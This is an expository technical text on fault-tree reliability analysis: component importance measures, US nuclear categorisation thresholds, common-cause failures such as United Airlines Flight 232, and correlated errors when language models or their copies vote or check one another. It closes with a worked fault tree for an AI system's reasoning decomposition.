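Birnbaum importance and achievement worth show which components are fatal if they fail, and a component's own failure probability has no effect on its rank. They rank the valve and the power supply far above the pumps. Fussell-Vesely importance and reduction worth rank the pumps first and the valve last because they show which components contribute most to system failures now. A component that fails often can therefore rank high even if its failure is usually harmless. Both rankings are right, since they measure different things.

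*On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) connects the two rankings by proving that, if failures are independent, making a component perfect reduces *Q* by the component's Birnbaum importance multiplied by its failure probability. A pump has a twentieth of the power supply's Birnbaum importance but is 25 times as likely to fail, so perfecting one pump would reduce *Q* 1.25 times as much as perfecting the power supply.

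### Protecting, inspecting and improving

Someone who has to protect the system should use achievement worth or Birnbaum importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend achievement worth for deciding which failures to prevent and which to prepare for with contingency plans. In the cooling system, this would mean keeping a spare power supply at hand and making sure nobody can close the valve by mistake, even though both components rarely fail.

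For protection against a deliberate attack, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip suggest a different measure, the reduction in *Q* from making a component perfect. Under this measure, the guards would go to the pumps. That seems right only if the failure probabilities already account for the attacker, because a saboteur who can reach one component will choose the valve or the power supply. They have a separate measure for the saboteur, the probability that breaking a component will bring down a system that is still working. This probability is 0.995 for the valve, 0.995 for the power supply and 0.047 for a pump.

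Inspection has two purposes, which call for different measures. If the reactor has just lost its water and a technician wants to know where to look first, Fussell-Vesely importance is the natural guide, since it is the probability that a cut set containing the component has failed, given that the system has failed. Achievement worth is more useful for keeping a reliable part reliable. An inspector who looked only at the current sources of failure would neglect the valve until it began to stick.

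Reduction worth measures the most that upgrading a component could reduce *Q*. Perfecting one pump would reduce *Q* from 0.00549 to 0.0030, more than any other single upgrade could. Real upgrades are rarely perfect, but a pump is still the best choice if the engineer can halve the failure probability of any one component. If the engineer can only subtract 0.001 from one failure probability, choosing the valve or the power supply would reduce *Q* about 20 times as much as choosing a pump. Birnbaum importance measures this effect per unit of probability removed. More frequent testing may be the cheapest improvement. Testing both standby pumps every 500 hours instead of every 1,000 would halve their failure probabilities and reduce *Q* by about a third, to 0.0036.

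*Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) proposes using the two worths to set priorities for inspection, reliability assurance and the backfitting of existing plants. Such priorities can save a lot of effort because, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, in many past fault trees fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability.

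### Thresholds in US nuclear regulation

American nuclear plants use importance measures to decide how much care each component needs. Under a 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, a plant's owner may apply to relax the special requirements for testing, documentation and quality control on components that matter little to safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) is the industry's procedure for sorting the components, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, based a draft regulatory guide on an earlier draft of it. The procedure treats a component as a candidate for the safety-significant category if it meets any of three conditions:

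- Its Fussell-Vesely importance, summed over all the ways it can fail, exceeds 0.005.
- Its achievement worth exceeds 2 for at least one way it can fail on its own.
- The achievement worth exceeds 20 for a common-cause failure that includes it.

The top event here is damage to the reactor core or a large early release of radioactivity, not the failure of one system. A component qualifies if it contributes to more than half a per cent of that risk, or if its failure would more than double it. The threshold for common-cause failures is higher because they disable two or more redundant components at once. If the cooling system were the whole plant, all four of its components would qualify easily, so these thresholds are useful only for trees with many more events.

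The Nuclear Energy Institute illustrates the conditions with a valve that has two redundant partners. None of the valve's failure modes has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but together they total 0.0108. The failure of this valve alone would multiply the risk by at most 1.7, which is below the threshold, but a common cause that stopped all three valves from opening would multiply it by 54. The valve therefore qualifies on two of the three conditions, although an analyst who considered only its individual failures and their achievement worth would have missed it.

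A component that falls below every threshold goes through two more checks before it counts as unimportant. Analysts first repeat the calculation with more pessimistic and more optimistic figures for human error and common-cause failures, and again with no equipment out for maintenance. A panel of experts then reviews the result. The panel may promote a component but may not demote one that the main risk assessment has classed as safety-significant.

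The thresholds have little theory behind them. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes applications that required both a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005 and an achievement worth above 2, unless either was very high. A component with scores of 0.006 and 1.7 would count as unimportant under that rule but not under the 2005 procedure. The committee wrote that nobody knew how such choices related to the frequency of core damage, and that any choice of criteria was likely to be somewhat arbitrary.

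### Importance without failure data

An analyst who has no failure data can set every failure probability to one half. A component's Birnbaum importance then depends only on the structure function. It is the fraction of combinations of the other components' states in which whether the component works determines whether the system works. For the valve, this is true in three of the eight combinations, those in which the power supply and at least one pump work, so its importance is 0.375. The power supply has the same importance. For each pump, it is true in only one combination, so the importance is 0.125.

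Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip observe that John Banzhaf used the same quantity in 1965 to measure voting power, as the chance that one voter can change the result when everyone else votes at random. Mathematicians call it the influence of a variable on a Boolean function. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) defines it as the probability that flipping the variable changes the function's value when all the inputs are random.

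Mathematicians have studied whether every variable can have a small influence at once, which for a designer means asking whether every component can be unimportant. If a function of *n* variables equals 1 for half of its inputs, the average influence is at least 1/*n*. One might hope to spread the influence evenly, so that each of a thousand components had an influence of only a thousandth. Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), proved that this is impossible for large *n*. If a function equals 1 with probability *p*, where *p* is at most one half, then at least one variable has an influence of at least

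*C* *p* (log *n*) / *n*,

where *C* is a positive constant that is the same for every function and every *n*.

In their proof, Kahn and colleagues write the function as a sum of simple terms, one for each set of variables, and weight each set by the square of its term's coefficient. A variable's influence is proportional to the total weight of the sets that contain it, so if every influence were small, most of the weight would have to lie on small sets. For each variable, they then consider a second function, which is nonzero only where that variable decides the outcome. If the variable has little influence, this function is rarely nonzero, and Beckner's inequality shows that such a function cannot have most of its weight on small sets. These two requirements contradict each other when all the influences are below the bound.

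The bound can't be improved except in its constant, because every variable in the "tribes" function has an influence of the order of (log *n*)/*n*. *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions* (Cherniavsky and Rudra, 2005) discusses this function. As a fault tree, it is an OR gate over many AND gates of equal size. For example, a system might have 1,416 components in 177 groups of eight and fail if all eight members of any group fail. If each component has a failure probability of one half, the system fails almost exactly half the time, and each component has an influence of about 0.0039, which is more than five times 1/*n*. Components have a much larger influence, about 0.021 each, in a voting gate that has 1,415 inputs and fails when most of them fail.

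Kahn and colleagues apply the theorem repeatedly to show that a small fraction of the variables can control almost any outcome. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* describes this as bribing voters. Under majority rule, bribing a number of voters proportional to √*n* is enough to bias the result, and under any rule a number proportional to *n*/log *n* is enough. Ajtai and Linial constructed a rule that requires at least on the order of *n*/(log *n*)² bribes, and whether any rule requires more is an open question.

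These results restrict a designer less than they seem to, because the bound shrinks with *p*. If any one of twenty parallel pumps can supply enough water, each has an influence of only about one in 500,000. This is consistent with the theorem because the system fails in only one of the roughly one million combinations of working and failed pumps. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to other failure probabilities, but the bound still shrinks in proportion to the probability of the top event. A designer can therefore make every component unimportant by making system failure very rare, but cannot make them all so unimportant if the system is about as likely to fail as not.

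### Errors in the failure probabilities

Fussell-Vesely rankings, which are based on where failures come from, can be very sensitive to the input figures. If each pump's failure probability were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the pair would fail with probability 0.0016, and the power supply would rank highest. At 0.01, each pump's score would be 0.03 instead of 0.46. Birnbaum rankings are more stable here, since the valve and the power supply rank above the pumps unless each pump's failure probability exceeds about 0.6.

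Real failure data are often much less precise than this. Stamatelatos and colleagues reproduce some of the data used to assess the Space Shuttle's risk, in which the failure rate of a burst disk in one of the power units has an "error factor" of 15. This means that the true rate could plausibly be 15 times higher or lower than the median estimate, a 225-fold range. Stamatelatos and colleagues argue that rankings often survive such uncertainty because the importances of different events tend to differ by orders of magnitude. In the cooling system, the Birnbaum importances do differ that much, but the Fussell-Vesely importances of 0.46 and 0.36 are too close for their order to be reliable.

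Uncertainty can also change the estimate of *Q* itself. The usual method is to draw each failure probability at random from its plausible range, calculate *Q*, and repeat this thousands of times. If two pumps of the same model share one estimate, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise drawing a single value for both. If the pumps' true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, its average is still 0.05, but the average probability that both pumps fail is 0.0041 instead of 0.0025, and *Q* rises to 0.0071.

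An error in one figure affects every component's score, because the formulas for Fussell-Vesely importance and achievement worth divide by *Q*. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns about plants where a deliberately pessimistic estimate of internal flooding dominates the total and makes everything else look unimportant. It recommends calculating the measures twice, with and without flooding, and keeping any component that exceeds a threshold either time. Leaving out a source of risk also distorts the scores. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives fires, human performance and shutdown periods as examples.

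### Pairs and larger groups

Each of the four measures is based on changing one component at a time, so it can miss the effect of changing several together. Each pump has an achievement worth of 9.6, but the loss of both has an achievement worth of 182, the same as the loss of the valve. An analyst also cannot add the scores of single components to get the score of a group. The pumps' Fussell-Vesely scores add up to 0.91, but their joint score is 0.46, because both scores come from the same cut set.

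Analysts can calculate measures for a pair directly, although a system with a thousand components has almost half a million pairs. Przybyłowski (2024) studies the joint influence of a set of variables, which is the probability that, after random values for all the other variables, the outcome depends on every variable in the set. For the two pumps, this is the probability that the valve and the power supply both work, or one quarter when every failure probability is one half. Przybyłowski proves that for any fixed size *d*, some set of *d* variables has a joint influence of at least

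*W* (log *n* / *n*)^*d* / 10,

where *W* is the total weight, in the sense used by Kahn and colleagues, of sets of at least *d* variables. With *d* = 1 this is essentially the 1988 theorem. A system whose outcome depends heavily on combinations of components must therefore contain some pair or larger group with a certain minimum of joint influence, however little its members matter alone.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in its letter that a regulatory decision may affect a group of components at once. Suppose the plant's owner relaxes the maintenance of one pump and its failure probability triples to 0.15. *Q* then nearly doubles, to 0.0105. But a rule that relaxes the maintenance of one pump will normally apply to the other as well, and if both probabilities triple, *Q* rises to 0.0254, more than four times its original value.

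## Checking that redundant components fail independently

The calculations for the cooling system so far assume that its two pumps, each broken with probability 0.05, fail independently. But the pumps may be the same model, stand in the same room and be serviced by the same mechanic. If the mechanic fills both with the wrong oil, neither may run when the reactor needs cooling. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several redundant components fail together.

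To include it in the tree, the analyst adds a basic event C, "a shared cause disables both pumps", under each pump branch. Both branches then fail when

(P1 + S + C)(P2 + S + C) = S + C + P1 P2,

so the minimal cut sets of the whole system become {V}, {S}, {C} and {P1, P2}. The pair is still there, but a single event can now do the same damage. An analyst who left out C would conclude that, as long as the power is on, losing both pumps always takes two separate failures.

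C resembles the power supply, S, but S has its own place in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues use "common cause" for dependencies that the tree does not model explicitly. An analyst who thinks the wrong oil is a serious danger can give it its own basic event, and C then covers only the remaining shared causes.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a single engine failure disabled all three hydraulic systems of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Hydraulic pressure moves the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and the DC-10 has three systems so that the pilots keep control if one fails. In a fault tree, the three hydraulic failures would sit under an AND gate and form a cut set of order three.

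The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes what happened to United Airlines Flight 232, which left Denver for Chicago and Philadelphia with 296 people on board. The aircraft was a DC-10, which has one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. An hour and seven minutes after take-off, the crew heard a loud bang and the airframe shuddered. The tail engine had failed, and the captain called for the shutdown checklist. While working through it, the flight engineer saw that the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid quantity read zero.

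The aircraft had begun a descending right turn that the first officer could not stop. The captain took over and found that the controls had no effect, so he levelled the wings by reducing the left engine's thrust. The crew also deployed an airflow-driven generator to power an auxiliary hydraulic pump, but this did not restore pressure. Judging by the gauges, the same engine failure had also made this backup of little use, because the hydraulic system had lost its fluid.

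An off-duty training pilot travelling as a passenger steered with the throttles of the two wing engines, one in each hand. Controllers had intended the aircraft to land on an 8,999-foot runway at Sioux City, but left turns were so difficult that the captain continued towards a closed 6,600-foot runway. Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the right wing tip struck the ground, and the aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people. The official count lists another passenger, who died 31 days later, as seriously injured.

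A fatigue crack started at a flaw in the metal of a fan disk at the front of the tail engine, and it grew until the disk burst. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, the debris damaged all three hydraulic systems, which were in the tail section. The disk burst was therefore a cut set of order one, however reliable each hydraulic system was by itself.

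The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of United's overhaul facility to find the crack, because its inspection procedures made too little allowance for human limitations. In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, a pilot's commentary, Albright disagrees. He argues that an engine failure should not have been able to disable all three hydraulic systems, and blames the way the FAA certified aircraft. The two explanations seem compatible, since better inspection would have made the engine failure less likely and a different layout might have kept it from being fatal. The NTSB also listed the protection of the hydraulic systems from engine debris among the safety issues.

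### The beta factor

The most common way to estimate the probability of a shared failure is the beta-factor model. Beta, written β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partners. If each of two components fails with total probability *q*, the probability of losing both is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the chance that both fail separately.

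Suppose a tenth of the pump failures are shared. The shared cause then has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and each pump fails on its own with probability 0.045. Adding up the four minimal cut sets gives

0.001 + 0.002 + 0.005 + 0.045² = 0.0100.

Without the shared cause, the sum was 0.0055. Each pump is as reliable as before, and nine in ten of its failures are still independent, but the probability that the reactor gets no water has almost doubled. The shared cause now accounts for half of that probability.

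The effect is greater with more components. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures are shared by all three, the chance is about one in 100,000, 10,000 times higher. Even if only one failure in a thousand were shared, losing all three to a shared cause would be a thousand times as likely as losing them to separate failures.

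A common cause also changes which improvements are worth making. If the pumps fail independently, adding a third reduces the probability of system failure from 0.0055 to 0.0031. If β is 0.1 and the shared cause disables all three pumps, adding the third reduces that probability only from 0.0100 to 0.0081, because the shared cause has a probability of 0.005 however many pumps there are. Halving β for the original two pumps reduces it slightly more, to 0.0078.

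### Estimating beta

Analysts estimate β from records of past failures. Suppose the records for many similar pairs of pumps contain 90 occasions when one pump failed alone and five when both failed from the same cause. That makes 100 pump failures, of which ten were shared, so the estimate of β is 0.1.

The fraction of failures that have a shared cause, β, is hard to estimate mainly because such failures are rare. For a count of five shared failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.6 to 11.7, so β could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.21. Combining records from many plants gives a larger count, but the plants may differ in their equipment and maintenance. Deciding which failures had a shared cause also takes judgement, because the records may not show whether two pumps broke down in the same week by coincidence.

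The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. This assumption makes no difference for a pair, but in a group of four, a maintenance error might affect only two. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention more elaborate models, such as the Multiple Greek Letter and alpha-factor models, which give separate probabilities to shared failures of two components, three components and so on, but need even more data. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with several values of β, and to investigate further only if the result changes much. The result for the cooling system does change much, with *Q* rising from 0.0060 at a β of 0.01 to 0.0146 at a β of 0.2.

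### Searching for shared causes

A common cause is most dangerous when it can produce every event in a minimal cut set, so the analyst checks what the components in each minimal cut set of order two or more have in common, such as their manufacturer, location, maintenance crew, test procedure or operating environment. Comparing locations would have shown that all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 ran through the tail, next to an engine.

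Stamatelatos and colleagues give four kinds of cause to look for:

- A design or material flaw, such as weak metal in several turbopumps.
- An installation error, such as check valves that someone fitted backwards and nobody tested afterwards.
- A maintenance error, such as several valves left in the wrong position.
- A harsh environment, such as vibration, radiation, moisture or contamination.

One rule of thumb is to include a common-cause event wherever identical active components provide redundancy. Active components are those that act in response to a signal, such as pumps and motor-operated valves, as opposed to pipes and wires. If a human error could disable two or more components, the analyst should always give that error its own event and use the same name wherever it appears in the tree. The same precaution revealed that the shared power supply was a single-point failure.

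### Programs that different people wrote

An engineer can avoid some shared manufacturing defects by buying the two pumps from different companies. Software needs this kind of diversity even more, because identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes. Algirdas Avižienis and others developed a method called N-version programming from the 1970s. Separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, a system built from three fairly reliable programs could be extremely reliable.

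John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

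The 27 versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On a few inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

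The programmers had not copied from each other, so the common cause had to lie in the problem they were solving. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to particular faults. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the program. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping programmers apart does not prevent the second kind, because some inputs are harder for everyone to handle correctly.

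Supporters of N-version programming objected that the experiment's programmers were students and that the development process lacked the controls and testing the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether the versions failed independently, and had never claimed that N-version programming was useless. They seem to be right. One counterexample is enough to show that engineers can't assume independence, but the tenfold excess of shared failures may not apply to professional programmers or other problems.

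### Different language models

People often use language models as redundant components by asking several the same question and taking the most common answer. This is a voting gate, like the one for the three surveyors who measured the bridge. It fails most often when the models get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models will agree on many questions simply by being right. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

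| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance figures assume that models pick among the wrong options at random. These figures are easy to exceed because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people who fell for them would also agree more often than chance predicts. But agreement on wrong answers makes a vote less reliable, whatever its cause.

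Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more on their errors. Choosing models from different companies only partly solves this, because more accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

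Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested how shared errors affect voting by giving 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Four models beat the vote on their own, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

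The shortfall comes mainly from the models failing together, rather than from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. The average accuracy of the 15 models was 0.746, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. The vote still did much better than the average model, so it may be worthwhile for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

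On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so anyone who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always find it among the models' answers. Manrique and colleagues also looked for the causes of the most widespread failures. Some questions depended on a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling more recent than their training data. Models tended to miss options such as "none of the above". One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Adding a sixteenth model would not fix any of these problems, but supplying the missing document might fix several failures at once.

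Correlated errors also weaken checks, because a checker is more likely to miss mistakes that it tends to make itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the error. The overestimate was especially large for models from the grader's own company. Multiplying the model's error rate by the checker's average miss rate would therefore underestimate the chance that a wrong answer gets through.

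### Copies of the same model

One form of redundancy is to ask several copies of the same language model one question. Their answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports tests of teams of up to 30 copies of each of 13 open-weight models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation between the copies' correctness ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78, where 0 would mean that the copies failed independently and 1 that they were all right or all wrong together.

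The copies answered separately, so they did not influence each other. Their results are correlated because some questions are easier for the model than others. If it answers one question correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, nearly all its copies will succeed on the first and fail on the second. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson had found a similar effect among their programmers.

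Fortuna and Bertalanič express the loss as an effective team size. A team of *N* copies with correlation ρ is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.78, 30 copies are worth 1.27. Increasing the team from two to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But the chance that at least one copy was right rose much more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it went from 34.3 per cent for one copy to 54.4 per cent for 30.

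All 13 models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. Larger models that reason first may behave differently. Two of the models reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and their copies had a lower correlation, 0.66 compared with 0.81 for the other models. Going from one copy to 30 improved their votes by 7.2 and 2.8 points, but changed the other models' votes by at most one point in either direction.

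### The floor under the error rate

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a simple model to show why adding copies eventually stops helping. Each copy is wrong with probability ε < 1/2. With probability ρ, a common shock makes all the copies give the result of a single draw. Otherwise, each copy is right or wrong independently.

If the shock occurs, the copies are all wrong with probability ε, and voting cannot help. If it does not, the vote is wrong only when most of the *N* copies are wrong. Calling that probability *B*(*N*), the error rate of the vote is

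*E*(*N*) = ρε + (1 − ρ)*B*(*N*).

As the number of copies grows, *B*(*N*) shrinks towards zero but the first term, ρε, does not change, so the error rate approaches a floor of ρε. The probability that any two copies are both right is ρε(1 − ε) higher than it would be if they were independent, so ρ is the correlation between them.

For copies that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the formula gives these error rates:

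| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Floor | 0% | 10.0% | 15.6% |

The common-shock calculation is nearly the same as the beta-factor calculation. For two pumps with a failure probability of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1, the common-shock model gives a 0.0073 chance that both fail, and the beta-factor model gives 0.0070. Both models have the same floor of 0.005.

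The error floor, ρε, also helps to decide how to use a fixed amount of computing. Anchan and Sen compare a vote among many copies with a single copy that reasons for longer. The single copy eventually makes fewer errors than the vote if longer reasoning can reduce its error rate below ρε, but otherwise the vote is more accurate.

But the correlation alone does not determine the floor. A very large vote goes wrong on exactly the questions that a single copy gets wrong more than half the time. Suppose a model is never wrong on half of its questions and is wrong 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 20 per cent and its correlation is 0.25, so the common-shock model predicts a floor of 5 per cent. The true floor is zero, because the correct answer wins a very large vote on every question.

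The true floor can also be higher. Anchan and Sen prove that it is at most

ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

With an error rate of 5.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.12, the common-shock model gives a floor of 0.7 per cent, but the true floor could be as high as 3.1 per cent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that the common-shock model is too optimistic for the models they tested. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, single answers were wrong 16.9 per cent of the time. With the average correlation of 0.78, the common-shock model would put the error floor at about 13 per cent. But they estimate that an unlimited number of copies would improve accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any of their benchmarks, which puts the floor above 15 per cent. The likely reason is that a model often gets a hard question wrong 80 or 90 per cent of the time instead of every time, so its occasional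 correct answers lower the correlation but are outvoted.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive another floor from different assumptions. They consider true-or-false questions and give each model a hidden score that is partly shared and partly its own, with an error whenever the score falls below a threshold. If the scores have correlation ρ, then even the best possible way of combining infinitely many models has an error rate of

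Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, this is 11.7 per cent. It isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent in the table, because here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores instead of errors. But both models predict that redundancy stops helping well before the error rate reaches zero.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if the models were independent, the best team would be the most accurate models. When models are correlated, it may be better to include a weaker one that makes different mistakes. On one medical question, four models from different families, with an average accuracy of 72 per cent, reach the right answer by majority, while a group of mostly GPT models, with an average of 81 per cent, gets it wrong. One example proves little, but their method, which picks models for the new information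 they add, also did better than picking the most accurate models on all three datasets they tried.

### When wrong answers scatter

The common-shock calculation assumes that the correct answer needs more than half of the votes, which is too strict for questions with many possible answers. Suppose 40 per cent of the copies give the correct cost of the bridge, and the other 60 per cent are spread equally over six wrong figures. Each wrong figure gets 10 per cent, so the correct one wins. If all the wrong copies gave the same figure, the correct one would lose. Anchan and Sen note that taking the most common answer succeeds whenever the correct answer has a majority, and sometimes when it does not.

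Arithmetic slips probably lead to more varied wrong answers than shared misconceptions do, because there are many ways to miscalculate. This may help explain why voting works well when models write out their reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a single chain of reasoning with self-consistency, which samples several chains from one model and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 48.59 to 53.21 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 74.22 to 80.79 per cent, a much larger gain than Fortuna and Bertalanič found for most models that answered first.

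Making the answers more random does not have the same effect. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of one model, the correlation fell and at least one copy was right on more questions, but the vote's accuracy did not change. The additional answers were spread over wrong options, and the correct answer still did not win the vote on the questions where it had been losing. A lower correlation is therefore not enough to show that a vote has improved.

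Voting always fails when the most common answer is wrong, even if a minority has reasoned correctly. Yang and colleagues tried to correct such cases with a program that arranges the agents' reasoning in a tree, finds where they disagree and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. It corrected 65 per cent of these cases on GSM8K and 82 per cent on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. Over all questions, it was about 3 points more accurate than majority voting. But the model that compares the branches can make the same mistake as the majority, so this check is also subject to common-cause failure.

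For numerical estimates, averaging answers from different models may reduce error more than averaging answers from copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models to estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale. About 87 per cent of a model's squared error was a consistent bias on each question. Averaging a model's own answers cannot remove that bias, so teams of a single model reduced the error by only about 6 per cent. A team of five small models from different developers had an error 26 per cent below that of its average member and was more accurate than its best member. On questions with exact answers, mixed teams did not beat their best member.

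## Drawing a fault tree for a reasoning decomposition

An analyst can turn a decomposition tree into a fault tree once the subquestions and the way their answers combine will no longer change. The top event is again "the root answer is wrong", and the basic events are the separate ways a source, a subanswer or a step can go wrong.

### Rules of translation

| In the decomposition | In the fault tree |
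|---|---|
| A step needs all of several subanswers | An OR gate, because one wrong subanswer is enough to make the step wrong |
| A step takes the majority of *n* subanswers | A *k*-out-of-*n* gate, where *k* is the smallest number of wrong subanswers that leaves no correct majority |
| A later check covers a subanswer | An AND gate that joins "the subanswer is wrong" and "the check misses it" |
| Several subanswers rely on one source or context | One basic event, repeated under each of those subanswers |
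| A person or a model split the question | A basic event, "the split is wrong" |
| A step combines the subanswers | A basic event, "the combining step is wrong" |

For a vote among five subanswers, for example, *k* is 3.

Several subanswers may depend on the same source, such as a document they quote or a statement in the prompt. If the prompt gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening, every subanswer that uses the year may be wrong. The tree should include the shared source explicitly as a common cause because, as *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) explains, the usual formulas treat basic events as independent.

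The last two rules are easy to forget because no subquestion corresponds to them. The root answer can be wrong even when every subanswer is right, either because the split left out something important or because the system added two numbers it should have multiplied.

A check often needs a second basic event, because it can also spoil a correct answer. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, solve 500 competition mathematics problems, then look for its own mistakes and try again. The second attempt repaired 39 of the 103 wrong answers but spoiled 27 of the 397 right ones. In another test, a separate model, trained to find faulty steps, told Qwen3-8B where the mistake was. This repaired 69 answers and spoiled 42. Accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.8 per cent, but the check had introduced 42 of the 76 remaining errors. A fault tree with only the event "the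 check misses the error" would leave out those 42.

### The old bridge

Suppose someone asks an AI system what an old bridge cost in today's money. The system looks up the original cost three times in one document and keeps the figure that at least two of the lookups return. It then looks up a price index, which shows how much prices have risen since, and multiplies the two numbers. It also finds the bridge's length but never uses it.

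Each lookup misreads the document with probability 0.10. The document itself gives a wrong cost with probability 0.03, the price index is wrong with probability 0.02, and the multiplication is wrong with probability 0.01. These errors are independent, and the split is correct. The fault tree looks like this:

- The cost in today's money is wrong (OR)
  - The original cost is wrong (2-out-of-3)
    - Lookup 1 gives a wrong cost (OR)
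      - Lookup 1 misreads the document (L1)
      - The document is wrong (D)
    - Lookup 2 gives a wrong cost (OR)
      - Lookup 2 misreads the document (L2)
      - The document is wrong (D)
    - Lookup 3 gives a wrong cost (OR)
      - Lookup 3 misreads the document (L3)
      - The document is wrong (D)
  - The price index is wrong (I)
  - The multiplication is wrong (M)

D appears three times, just as the power supply appeared under both pumps. Lookups 1 and 2 both give a wrong cost when

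(L1 + D)(L2 + D) = D + L1 L2,

and the other two pairs expand in the same way. The top event is therefore

*T* = D + I + M + L1 L2 + L1 L3 + L2 L3,

which has six minimal cut sets.

| Error | Probability | Minimal cut sets that contain it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | 0.03 | {D} | Fatal |
| The price index is wrong | 0.02 | {I} | Fatal |
| The multiplication is wrong | 0.01 | {M} | Fatal |
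| Lookup 1 misreads the document | 0.10 | {L1, L2}, {L1, L3} | Masked |
| Lookup 2 misreads the document | 0.10 | {L1, L2}, {L2, L3} | Masked |
| Lookup 3 misreads the document | 0.10 | {L1, L3}, {L2, L3} | Masked |
| The length is wrong | Any | None | Inconsequential |

The tree has no recoverable errors because it has no checks.

A wrong length is harmless only if the system ignores the length. Suppose the length is ten times too large and is in a language model's context while the model chooses between cost figures. The model might reject the correct cost as too low for such a long bridge. The fault tree has to show the inputs the system used, which may differ from those specified in the decomposition.

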